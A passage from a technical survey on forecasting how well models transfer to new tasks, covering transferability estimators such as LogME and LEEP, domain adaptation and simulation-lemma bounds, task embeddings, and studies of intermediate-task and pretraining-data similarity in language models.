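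Small changes to the experiment often changed which estimator performed best. The study ranked the five estimators by quality in each variation, then used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings from pairs of variations that differed in one respect. In tests on labeling each pixel of an image, the average tau was 0.23 when only the target dataset changed and 0.60 when only the pool of models changed. For ordinary image classification, the averages were higher, at 0.62 and 0.80.

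No estimator was best in both kinds of task. For choosing between source datasets in pixel labeling, LogME was best in 56% of the variations and N-LEEP in 4%. For choosing between network designs in image classification, N-LEEP was best in 73%, LogME in 17% and LEEP in 1%.

The 715,000 variations are weaker evidence than they appear. The pixel-labeling variations all reuse the results of 17 models, each fine-tuned on 16 datasets, and the classification variations reuse those of 19 models on nine datasets. The study took thousands of overlapping subsets of these models, which is a good way to test whether a conclusion depends on a few of them but cannot show what would happen with entirely different models or datasets.

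In their survey *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is still little agreement on which estimator is most reliable. They sensibly advise choosing one whose assumptions fit the application, but a user who has only the new task cannot easily check which assumptions hold.

### Models of similar quality

A more basic objection is that the usual tests are too easy. Singh and colleagues beat the best estimator with a fixed ranking that alternates between two families of networks, ResNet and DenseNet, from the largest model to the smallest, and puts the remaining models last. This works because the same models nearly always perform best. The largest, ResNet-152, came first on eight of the benchmark's ten datasets. The problem also occurs outside image classification. In LogME's published tests on language tasks, the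 model RoBERTa came first every time.

Singh and colleagues then removed the larger versions of each family, leaving seven of the 11 models. All six estimators fell below 0.6 on every dataset except those of textures and pets. Each estimator also dropped steeply on at least one dataset when a single model was removed. Singh and colleagues conclude that none of the six is reliable for choosing between models of similar size, as a developer with a fixed computing budget must.

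Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025) found the same weakness in an estimator that at first appeared to work well. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, they tested up to 15 models on recognizing the stages of an operation from video frames. The RAMIE dataset shows chest surgery in 13 stages, and AutoLaparo shows hysterectomies in seven. LogME reached a weighted Kendall's tau of about 0.83 on both datasets. TransRate reached about −0.19 on both, so it tended to rank the better models lower.

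Removing the strongest model lowered LogME's weighted Kendall's tau on AutoLaparo from 0.825 to 0.36. On RAMIE, removing the three strongest models lowered it from 0.835 to 0.24, and removing the three weakest as well lowered it to −0.07. LogME could separate very good models from very bad ones, but could not rank those in between. Weighted Kendall's tau can be high despite this, because placing one outstanding model correctly raises it substantially even if the estimator orders the others poorly.

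### Other kinds of pretraining, and the gain from transfer

Most tests use models pretrained on ImageNet. In *Benchmarking Transferability*, Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025) also pretrained the same 11 network designs on four smaller datasets and repeated the comparison on up to 11 targets. When the models were pretrained on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet, LogME's average weighted tau fell from 0.53 to 0.26. ETran, which also checks whether the target images resemble those the model learned from, fell from 0.56 to 0.14. But a third estimator, SFDA, did about as well with models pretrained on a dataset of flowers (0.51) as with ImageNet models (0.50).

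Sorkhei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 42,000 experiments on 23 existing measures, 11 network designs and 16 datasets. They tested the prediction of two outcomes, the model's final accuracy and the relative gain from pretraining:

gain = (accuracy with pretraining − accuracy from random starting weights) / accuracy with pretraining.

A model may reach 95% accuracy on an easy task without gaining anything from pretraining. Some of the 23 measures were distances between source and target images, like those in the previous section. When both the images and the task changed, greater similarity mostly went with a larger gain from pretraining. But the distances were poor predictors of final accuracy, which is what matters when deciding whether to deploy a system, and models often did worse on the more similar targets. Sorkhei and colleagues suggest that this is because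 the distances don't account for task difficulty or network design.

The k-NN score was the only measure whose average correlation was positive in every experiment. When only the network design varied, its weighted tau with final accuracy averaged 0.60 over 12 target datasets, about the same as N-LEEP's 0.61. For the gain from pretraining, the average correlation was 0.49 for k-NN and −0.12 for N-LEEP.

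The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. For final accuracy, k-NN's weighted tau was 0.93 on photographs of scenes, 0.34 on a dataset of pets and 0.31 on aerial images. N-LEEP reached 0.94 on the pets. None of the 23 competitors was a fixed ranking of models, the simple baseline that beat the other estimators, so the comparison doesn't show whether k-NN would beat it.

### Medical images

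Transfer is most useful when labeled data is scarce, as it often is in medical research. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) tested seven estimators, including LEEP, N-LEEP, the H-score and LogME, on eight medical targets. Every network they used was a ResNet-18 pretrained on one of 13 datasets. For each target, they computed the scores on the full training set and on samples of 5% to 75% of it, drawing five samples of each size with the same balance of classes.

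The choice of sample could reverse a recommendation. The smallest target dataset has 546 breast ultrasound images for training, so a 5% sample contains about 27. LogME ranked a model pretrained on blood cells first on four of the five samples and last on the fifth. LEEP was the most stable on small datasets, but its rank for one model still varied between first and fifth.

More data made the estimators' rankings more stable but not accurate. Even with the full training sets, these rankings agreed poorly with those that Claßen and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning every model. Agreement was poor whether Claßen and colleagues judged the fine-tuned models by accuracy or by AUROC, so the choice of outcome measure does not explain the failure.

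The true rankings were unstable too. On the ultrasound images, a model pretrained on colon tissue came second on one of the two outcome measures and 11th on the other. When the target task was to identify blood cells, every model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so their order reflected tiny differences. Some disagreement between scores and outcomes is therefore unavoidable, but it matters less when nearly any model would have been a good choice.

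The estimators did not identify negative transfer either. They rank source models against each other, so one always comes first, even when it would be better to use none of them. On three targets made from abdominal scans, existing models trained only on the target data slightly outperformed all of the fine-tuned ones. This is weak evidence that transfer did harm, because the two groups had somewhat different training procedures.

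### Using the scores to forecast deployment

All six estimators described above need labeled examples of the target task. Kazemi and colleagues tested a score that doesn't. They had the model label the target images itself, fine-tuned it on those labels for two passes through the data, and measured how far its weights moved. The less the weights move, the better the model is predicted to transfer. For models pretrained on ImageNet, this score averaged a weighted tau of 0.46, below LogME's 0.53. For models pretrained on CIFAR-100, it beat the three label-based estimators in the test but averaged only 0.33.

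A coding agent can fix the same bug with many different series of commands, so even a collection of successful runs would not supply a single right answer to compare with the model's features.

The scores also assume retraining. Wang and colleagues define a model's transferability as its expected accuracy on the target after retraining there. Swapping two target labels does not change any of the six scores, just as it does not change Task2Vec or the transport distance, because each method either uses the labels only to group the examples or learns from them what the model's outputs mean. A high score therefore does not show that the model would do well without retraining.

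The scores also don't give a success rate. The LEEP of −0.39 in the worked example means that LEEP's simple predictor typically gives the true label a probability of e^−0.39 ≈ 0.68, but the fine-tuned model might be right 75% or 99% of the time. The k-NN score is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier, not of the fine-tuned model. To turn either score into a forecast, a developer would need records of scores and outcomes from earlier tasks, and the relation between the two would have to hold for the new task. The changes from dataset to dataset make that doubtful.

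If a developer has labeled examples and doesn't plan to fine-tune, it is more direct to run the system on the examples and count its successes. With 200 independent examples and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is about three percentage points.

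## When does similarity between tasks guarantee similar performance?

Transferability scores predicted well on some datasets and badly on others. A mathematical bound is more dependable because it holds for every pair of tasks that meets its assumptions. Researchers have proved such bounds for classifiers and for agents that act over many steps. But a forecaster often cannot check the assumptions before deployment, and on long tasks the bounds may allow almost any outcome.

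### The domain adaptation bound

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on source data and uses it on target inputs without further training. The domain adaptation bound of Ben-David and colleagues limits its error on the target:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of the classifier h on the source and the target. The divergence D measures how much the source and target inputs differ. Any two classifiers that the developer could have trained disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and D is the largest difference between those two fractions across all such pairs. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one of these classifiers can reach.

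The proof is short when there are two labels. Let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error, λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target inputs is at most D higher than on source inputs, where they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound. If the source error is 0.04, D is 0.06 and λ is 0.03, the target error is at most 0.13.

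A forecaster can estimate D from unlabeled inputs if the family of classifiers is not too complex. One way is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If even the best one does little better than guessing, D is small. But the joint error includes errors on the target, so estimating it requires target labels.

In the allow-or-refuse example, the requests are the same in both tasks, so D is 0, but the right answers are reversed. Any classifier's errors on the two tasks therefore add up to 1. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 4% of the source is wrong on 96% of the target. The joint error is then 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any target error. A forecaster who has only the requests can't distinguish this case from one in which the answers stayed the same.

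An embedding can also make two tasks look close by discarding the information that distinguishes them. If it turned every input into the same list of numbers, D would be 0, but no classifier using that embedding could do well on either task.

*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound that treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in the labeling rule. A classifier trained on the source falls short of the best available classifier for the target by at most the sum of a sampling error term, twice the average difference between the two labeling rules, and twice the total variation distance between the input distributions (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of inputs). More source data reduces only the sampling error term, so it does not correct for reversed labels.

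A small value of either bound guarantees a low error, or an error close to the best possible, but a large value does not mean that the classifier will fail.

### How small differences add up over many steps

An agent's actions affect the situations it meets later, whereas a classifier's answers usually don't affect its later inputs. The standard mathematical description of an agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability P(s̃|s, a) of reaching state s̃ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value V^π(s) of a policy π is the expected total reward from following π from state s onwards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

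The simulation lemma compares the value of the same policy in two MDPs that share their states and actions. Suppose that, in every state, the rewards differ by at most ε_R and the transition probabilities by at most ε_P in L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general result that gives the following limit for rewards between 0 and 1:

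|V₁^π(s) − V₂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P/(2(1 − γ)²).

If γ = 0.99 and both differences are 0.01, the rewards contribute 0.01/0.01 = 1 to the bound and the transitions contribute 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. The bound is therefore 50.5 out of a possible 100, even though the two tasks are almost identical at each step. A policy worth 80 in the source task could be worth less than 30 in the target.

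Transitions contribute so much more because one different step can change everything that follows. An L1 difference of 0.01 means about one step in 200 may lead to a different state. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such step is 39%. The lemma's bound covers the worst case, in which the agent never recovers.

The 50.5 is larger than it needs to be, partly because the lemma is loose. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original bound is quite loose and becomes uninformative at the high discount factors common in reinforcement learning, and derives a version that is as tight as possible. Counting each separation between the runs in the two tasks only once removes much of the slack. At every step, the runs can stay together with a probability of at least 0.995. Their rewards differ by at most 0.01 while they are together and by at most 1 after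 they separate. The table compares the two calculations for the same small differences between tasks.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma | Counting each departure once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.5 | 33.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5,005 | 835 |

A small difference at each step guarantees a small difference in value for short tasks, but it guarantees very little for long ones, even with the more careful calculation. Real losses may be much smaller than the guarantee allows, since a robot that drops a cup can often pick it up again, but the forecaster would have to know that mistakes in the particular task can be corrected. They would also have to know the transition probabilities, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar website or code repository.

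### Distances between states

The simulation lemma requires both tasks to have the same states. A bisimulation metric can do without this, because it compares states by what happens after each action. It began as a distance between states of one MDP. Tao and colleagues extend it to a state s in one MDP and a state s′ in another:

d(s, s′) = max over a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γW₁(P₁(·|s, a), P₂(·|s′, a); d) }.

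W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other, much like the transport distance for datasets. The distance between two states is d itself, so the definition is circular. We can calculate d by starting with a distance of 0 for every pair of states and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

In the simplest case, each task has one state and one action. The action gives a reward of 1 in one task and 0.9 in the other. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the distance satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so d = 1. The tasks' values are 10 and 9, which also differ by 1. Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values from two states never differ by more than the distance between the states.

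The distance can be much larger than the difference in value, because it depends on the action that differs most between the tasks. Suppose both tasks also have a button that gives a reward of 0 in one and 0.5 in the other, while the original action now gives 1 in both. No sensible agent presses the button, so performance is the same, but the distance is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Tao and colleagues also define a version that averages over the actions a particular policy takes, so a forecaster who knows how the agent behaves can avoid this problem.

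Their main result on transfer gives an upper bound on regret, the value lost by using the transferred policy instead of the target task's best one. Each target state is matched to a source state, and the agent acts as it would have acted there. If the policy was optimal in the source task, the regret is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between matched states. For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is below the highest possible value only if that distance is less than 0.5, and distances can be as high as 100 when γ = 0.99.

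The bound is looser still if the policy is suboptimal in the source task. It adds (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the policy's regret there, so at γ = 0.99, falling one point short of optimal in the source task adds 199 points to the bound.

Tao and colleagues tested the bound on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials for each discount factor γ from 0.1 to 0.9. The new bound held consistently, while an earlier measure of distance between MDPs failed to bound the regret. The tests did not include long tasks, with γ above 0.9, where the bound is weakest. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that most of their bounds become infinite as γ approaches 1.

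### Measures based on models and measures based on performance

*A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides measures of task similarity into two groups. Model-based measures compare parts of the tasks' MDPs, such as their states, rewards and transitions. They include bisimulation metrics and "compliance", the average probability that the source task would have produced the transitions observed in the target. Performance-based measures compare the policies that agents learn in the two tasks, or how much an agent's training on the source helps it learn the target.

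Performance-based measures are closer to what the forecaster wants to know, but most of them require first running the transfer experiment whose result the forecaster is trying to predict. Model-based measures can be computed beforehand if the forecaster knows the MDPs, but Visús and colleagues knew of no guarantee that the most similar source task would be similar enough to help. A compromise is to run each source policy on the target task for a few episodes and compare the rewards, which is a small test of the agent on the new task.

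Experiments with simple mazes show that much depends on how a forecaster uses a model-based distance. In *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues (2022) tested eight conditions, each with one target maze and 100 source mazes. They measured the distance between every source state and every target state, then used what the agent had learned in the source maze to set its starting estimates for similar states in the target. Agents learned faster with this distance than with an earlier one.

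But when Ashcraft and colleagues combined the state distances into one distance between mazes, it did not correlate with how well transfer worked. They tried both the largest mismatch between the two sets of states and the average transport cost. They suspect combining the distances loses the useful information. That is a problem for forecasting, because a forecaster usually wants one number per pair of tasks. The distances also changed with how they represented the maze, for example whether walking into a wall counted as an available action.

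Santara, Madan and colleagues (2019) report a more encouraging result in *ExTra*, also in grid worlds. They used bisimulation distances to decide which actions a learning agent should try first, and the agent's performance declined gradually as the source task became less similar to the target. This method only has to rank the actions available in one state, which is easier than predicting success on a whole task. As in the maze experiment, the agent kept learning in the target task, so neither experiment tested performance without further training.

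### Guarantees that hold on average

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. Its standard theory assumes that the training tasks and the new tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, rather than that individual tasks are similar. A developer can then estimate average performance across the distribution from a sample of tasks, as a pollster estimates public opinion from a sample of voters.

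Suppose the developer tests the finished agent once on each of n further tasks from that distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent's average success rate over the whole distribution is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the rate in the test. For 200 tasks and 95% confidence, the margin is about 10 percentage points. Guarantees based on the training tasks themselves need an extra allowance for overfitting, which shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

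The guarantee covers only the agent's average performance across tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If the average failure rate is 10%, at most a fifth of the tasks can have a failure rate of 50% or more, but we can't tell from the guarantee which tasks those are. If 95% of the tasks were bug-fixing and 5% were test-writing, an agent that succeeded at every bug-fixing task and failed every test-writing task would still average 95%.

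A company that wants to use the agent for test-writing has chosen the task rather than drawn it at random, perhaps because the work is unusually difficult or because its existing tools do it badly. The agent's average performance is then a poor guide to how well it will do this task, even if the task could have come from the training distribution.

### Similarity learned from agents' results

*Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents* (2023) defines similarity by the outcome that a forecaster wants to predict. In that paper, Mahajan, Tzannetos and colleagues call two tasks similar if an agent's success or failure on one is informative about its success or failure on the other. For an agent chosen at random from a population, let O_A be 1 if it succeeds on task A and 0 if it fails. The similarity of tasks A and B is their mutual information:

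I(O_A; O_B) = H(O_A) − H(O_A|O_B).

H(O_A) is the uncertainty about the result on A, and H(O_A|O_B) is the uncertainty that remains once the result on B is known. Suppose half the agents in a population solve A and half solve B. The similarity is 1 bit if the same agents solve both, because the result on one task then determines the result on the other, and 0 if success on A is unrelated to success on B.

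Under this definition, the similarity is again 1 bit if the agents that solve A are exactly those that fail B. If every agent solves both tasks, the similarity is 0, even though every agent gets the same result on both, because there was no uncertainty to remove. High similarity therefore means that the result on one task helps to predict the result on the other, whether or not the two results are the same.

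Mahajan and colleagues train a network to turn each task's starting state into an embedding. The training is meant to give two tasks a larger inner product when they are more informative about each other, and to give harder tasks a larger norm. The trained network can embed a task that no agent has tried. To predict an agent's result on such a task, they first test the agent on other tasks. They then average those results, giving the most weight to the tasks closest to the new one, and predict success if the average is above 0.5.

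Mahajan and colleagues tested this in two simple environments. In one, an agent moves along a line and collects the keys needed to open a door. In the other, it balances a pole on a moving cart. The quizzes had between 1 and 20 tasks, with 5,000 test predictions for each quiz size. Accuracy was close to the maximum possible, which is the accuracy of a predictor given each agent's true chance of success on the new task. The results were similar for new agents trained in a different way.

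This is the most direct evidence so far that closeness between tasks can predict an agent's success, but it comes from favorable conditions. The quiz tasks and the new task came from the same distribution, as meta-learning theory assumes, and the embedding used results from about 100 agents, which were easy to collect in simulation.

The embedding also depends on which agents are in the population. When Mahajan and colleagues used only agents that could not pick up keys, the tasks formed two clusters, those that required a key and those that did not. The embedding no longer separated tasks that required different keys, because every agent failed all of them. An embedding built from today's agents may likewise miss differences that matter for a more capable agent.

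### A small change that reverses the right action

Some pole-balancing tasks have nearly identical descriptions but require opposite behavior. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, which move the cart in opposite directions. The direction each action moves the cart depends on whether the force is positive or negative and whether the actions pull or push the cart.

| | Pulling | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
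| Positive force | Action 0 moves the cart left | Action 0 moves the cart right |
| Negative force | Action 0 moves the cart right | Action 0 moves the cart left |

Changing one setting reverses the effect of both actions, so a policy that kept the pole upright would push the cart the wrong way. Changing both settings restores the original effect. A distance that counts differences between task descriptions would therefore put the task with one changed setting closer to the original than the task with two, even though only the single change harms performance. The embedding learned from agents' results grouped the tasks correctly, by the direction in which action 0 moves the cart.

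This case is consistent with the simulation lemma. The same action leads to different next states in the two tasks, so their transition probabilities are far apart and the lemma does not guarantee similar performance. The case is a problem for forecasters who have only a description of each task and assume that similar descriptions mean similar MDPs.

The best action can also reverse when the MDPs are close. Suppose going left gives a reward of 0.51 and going right gives 0.49, and the new task swaps the two rewards. The best action is now going right, but an agent that keeps going left loses only 0.02 per step. The bounds limit how much value an agent loses, but not how much its actions differ from the best ones or how much retraining on the new task would change its behavior.

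### New combinations of familiar elements

A task can also be new when every part of it is familiar. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Obelisk Team, 2025) describes a test of this kind in a small grid world. Zombies chase the agent and reduce its score, and "angels" kill any zombie they touch. A single-use block can either kill one zombie or break open a door. In the test, several zombies are loose and the angels are locked in a room, so the best plan is to use the block to open the angels' door and let them kill the zombies.

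No training task contained zombies, angels and the single-use block together, though any two of them could appear. The agent had therefore seen how the parts behave and interact but had never been able to practice the plan. Before its one real attempt, it ran three imagined attempts in a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The Obelisk Team call running these imagined attempts "thinking".

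The agent rarely opened the angels' door in its first imagined attempt but did so more often in later ones. It scored higher after thinking than before, though its average score stayed well below the maximum of 8. To check that the imagined attempts caused the change, the team ran them in the true simulator and altered the reward the agent saw when an angel killed a zombie. With the normal reward of 2, the agent opened the door in 86% of real attempts. This fell to 61% with a reward of 0 and 25% with a penalty of 4. The agent was therefore using its imagined attempts, though the remaining 25% suggests it also had some tendency to open the door regardless.

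This is one agent on one test layout, so it doesn't show how often agents can solve new combinations, but it does show why similarity has trouble predicting whether they will. Every part of the test appears in the training tasks but the whole combination doesn't, so the test counts as familiar or new depending on whether a measure compares parts or combinations. The domain adaptation bound doesn't help either, because a classifier that can recognize the combination separates the test from the training tasks perfectly, so the divergence is at its maximum.

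The agent did much better when its predictions were more accurate. When the team replaced its learned world model with the true simulator, the agent's rate of opening the right door rose to about 85%. The agent's policy, its training tasks and the test stayed the same, so any forecast based only on the similarity between the tasks would have been the same in both cases.

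## How well does similarity predict transfer between language tasks?

Where theory guarantees little, researchers can check similarity against a record of what happened. Language tasks have a good record, because a standard experiment gives one number for each pair of tasks. A researcher fine-tunes a pretrained model on a source task, then on a target task, and compares it with a model fine-tuned only on the target. If the two models score p_s→t and p_t on the target, the relative transfer gain is

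g = (p_s→t − p_t) / p_t.

A model that scores 66 with the intermediate task and 60 without it has a gain of 10%. A gain below zero is negative transfer.

### Choosing an intermediate task

Vu, Wang and colleagues ran this experiment on a large scale in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*. They used BERT and 33 datasets, 11 each for text classification or regression, question answering, and sequence labeling (such as marking each word's part of speech). They tried every pair of datasets, in some runs with all the training data and in others with only 1,000 examples.

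Intermediate training helped most when target data was scarce. The best source of the same kind as the target gave an average gain of 5.4% with full data for both tasks, and 47.0% when the target had only 1,000 examples. Some helpful sources were very different from the target. Part-of-speech tagging, for example, was good preparation for DROP, a dataset of questions that require reasoning about a paragraph.

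Vu and colleagues made two embeddings of each dataset to predict the best source. The text embedding averages BERT's internal representations of the inputs and ignores the labels. The task embedding uses Fisher information, as Task2Vec does, so it also reflects the labels. They ranked the candidate sources by cosine similarity to the target and compared this with ranking them by number of training examples. The table shows the average rank each method gave the true best source when the target had 1,000 examples. Random ordering would give it an average rank of 16.5 among 32 sources, or 5.5 among 10.

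| Target tasks | Candidate sources | Dataset size | Text embedding | Task embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression | All 32 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Question answering | All 32 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Sequence labeling | All 32 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Classification and regression | 10 of the same kind | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Question answering | 10 of the same kind | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
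| Sequence labeling | 10 of the same kind | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

Both embeddings appear to predict transfer far better than dataset size does when the candidates include all 32 datasets. Much of this advantage disappears when every candidate is of the same kind as the target, and for question answering, dataset size is then a slightly better predictor. The embeddings were largely matching question-answering data to question-answering targets, which a person could have done from the descriptions. For sequence labeling, however, the task embedding still helped, while size was of little use because most of those datasets are about the same size.

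Neither embedding predicted that DROP would gain from sequence labeling, or that STS-B, a small collection of sentence pairs with similarity ratings, would be a useful source. When every dataset had only 1,000 examples, STS-B was the best source for six of the 11 classification and regression targets.

### Later comparisons

In 2025, Li and colleagues repeated the test on 22 of these datasets, and Fisher-based embeddings again beat the size rule. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across targets of 1 divided by the rank the method gave the best source. A few first places raise this average a lot, so a method can score well and still rank the best source low for many targets.

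Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, compared several methods on 13 sources and 10 targets. Their main measure was nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives credit for each source according to how useful it is and reduces the credit the further down the list it appears:

DCG = Σᵢ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1),

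nDCG = DCG of the predicted order / DCG of the true order.

Here relᵢ is the usefulness of the source in place i, which Lin and colleagues set to the target performance it leads to. Suppose three sources have usefulness 3, 2 and 1, so their credits before any reduction are 7, 3 and 1. The correct order has a DCG of 7 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 ≈ 9.39. The completely reversed order has a DCG of about 6.39, so its nDCG is still 0.68. Random orders have an average nDCG of 0.83.

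Random choice scored an nDCG of 77.89 out of 100, dataset size 78.00, and the better of two text embeddings 79.26. The best of the four methods used fine-tuned weights and scored 81.85. For this method, Lin and colleagues kept the language model T5 frozen and trained only a soft prompt, which is a set of 100 vectors placed before the input. They used the average of these vectors as the task's embedding.

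The lead of about four points over random choice made little practical difference. Average performance on the target tasks was 77.2 with no intermediate task, 77.6 with a random one, and 78.1 with the weight-based embedding's top-ranked one.

The embedding was also weaker on multiple-choice and question-answering targets, many of which require reasoning. Lin and colleagues measured this with regret@k, which is how far the best of a method's top k sources falls short of the best source overall, as a percentage of the best source's performance. If the best source gives a score of 80 and the best of the top k gives 78, regret is 2.5. With k = 1, the embedding's regret was 1.67 on multiple-choice targets and 1.02 on question answering. Choosing the largest dataset did better on both, with regrets of 1.44 and 0.88.

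Transfer is hard to predict partly because the best source task can change when the same experiment is run again, so a fixed distance between tasks can't predict the best source in every run. COPA, a question-answering task, has only 400 training examples. In three runs that differed only in their random seeds, its best source was a reading comprehension dataset (a gain of 8%), then a sentence-similarity dataset (17%), then a dataset for detecting duplicate questions (27%).

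Schulte, Hamborg and Akbik (2024) ran a much larger test in *Less is More*, pairing 1,553 source datasets with eight targets for over 12,000 combinations. Running 1,553 fine-tuned models on every new target would be slow, so for each source they trained an "embedding space map", a small linear function that approximates how fine-tuning on that source changes BERT's representation of a text. They then applied each map to the target's examples and scored the result with LogME.

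The average regret@5 was 2.95, so a user who fine-tuned on all five suggested sources and kept the best would reach about 97% of the best possible performance. But the first suggestion alone gave no significant gain, or a slight loss, on three of the eight targets. The comparison also left out random choice and dataset size as baselines, so it is unclear how much of the 97% is due to the maps.

| Method | Regret@5, five classification targets | Regret@5, three regression targets |
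|---|---|---|
| LogME on the fine-tuned source models | 0.12 | 1.64 |
| Embedding space maps with LogME | 1.91 | 4.69 |
| Share of vocabulary in common | 1.80 | 11.24 |
| Text embedding | 6.73 | 11.10 |
| Fisher task embedding | 13.08 | 3.02 |

On classification, the Fisher embedding was the worst of these methods, and counting shared words did about as well as the maps. On regression, the Fisher embedding beat the maps, and counting shared words came last. LogME did well on both, though its record on images is uneven. The pool of sources may have made selection easier, since rejecting bad sources is easier than ranking good ones. Schulte and colleagues collected the datasets automatically and acknowledge that some are nonsensical.

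### Closeness to the pretraining text

Most users of language models no longer fine-tune them. They give one pretrained model an instruction, perhaps with a few examples, and use the same model for every task. The main source of transfer is then the model's pretraining text, so it is natural to assume that the model does better on tasks that resemble that text.

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, tested whether similarity to pretraining data predicts performance. They used models whose pretraining text is public, including Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on a mostly English collection called the Pile. They first used a single task, in which the model had to tell whether a forum post came from a site about bicycles or one about theoretical computer science. As they translated more of each post into another language, the posts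 became less similar to the Pile and accuracy tended to fall.

They then compared different tasks, using the multiple-choice part of the BIG-bench Lite benchmark. They measured similarity by word-pair frequencies, by text embeddings and by how predictable a model found the text. None of the 30 correlations between similarity and performance was significant after correcting for the number of tests. For Pythia, the two largest correlations linked better scores to less similar tasks. The similarity measures also didn't agree with each other.

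Another experiment shows that the similarity between a task's text and the Pile doesn't account for how hard the question is. Yauney and colleagues kept the forum posts but asked whether each was written before or after noon. The text was about as close to the Pile as before, but accuracy dropped to chance.

They don't consider the assumption disproved, because their models were small and every benchmark task may have been close enough to the pretraining text. *LMD3* (2024) argues that the right measure could still explain a significant part of the variation in performance.

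The clearest positive evidence comes from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They measured closeness by unigram cross-entropy,

UCE = −Σ_w Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the share in the training text. Suppose a tiny benchmark consists half of the word "water" and half of "boils". If each makes up one in 1,024 words of the training text, UCE is 10 bits. If "boils" makes up only one in 4,096, UCE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 bits. A lower value means a closer match.

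Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on up to four text collections, using the same training method. On all 10 benchmarks, models were more accurate when their training collection was closer to the benchmark. To test whether closeness was the cause, they varied it within a collection by keeping only the documents that best matched seven target benchmarks. In the DCLM collection, accuracy on those seven rose by about 14 percentage points per bit of UCE, while average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Test questions copied into the training data explained little of the gain. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also reports that selecting documents by their similarity to benchmark examples improves performance.

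These results are compatible with the failure on BIG-bench Lite. Kim and colleagues compared training collections on the same benchmark, so the difficulty of the questions didn't change. Yauney and colleagues compared tasks of different difficulty while keeping the training collection fixed. A forecaster with a finished model and a new task also has fixed training data and tasks that vary in difficulty. UCE helps a developer choose training data, but a user can't predict from UCE alone which of two tasks the model will do better.

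Even when the benchmark was held constant, UCE did not rank the collections correctly for grammar, arithmetic or non-English tests. Nearly all the experiments used base models, which have not been further trained to follow instructions.

For recalling facts, frequency in the training text is a better predictor than similarity, because the model mostly needs to have seen the answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the model is more likely to recall facts that occur more often in the training text, and that this holds across languages.

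Similarity between a model's internal representations of tasks may predict transfer better than similarity between the tasks' text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes a test with 26 composite tasks, which combine simpler ones. The method represents each task by a vector taken from the model's internal activity. It then uses the accuracy curves of tasks with similar vectors to predict how accuracy on a held-out task will develop during pretraining. The predictions explained between 67% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. They were much less accurate when the method could draw only on simple tasks and not on other composite ones, with average error rising by 0.135 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

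### Familiar tasks in altered form

Researchers can control for difficulty by changing a familiar task while keeping the reasoning it requires. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. It used rules to keep each text consistent, so that, for example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. The models had to answer questions from the text provided.

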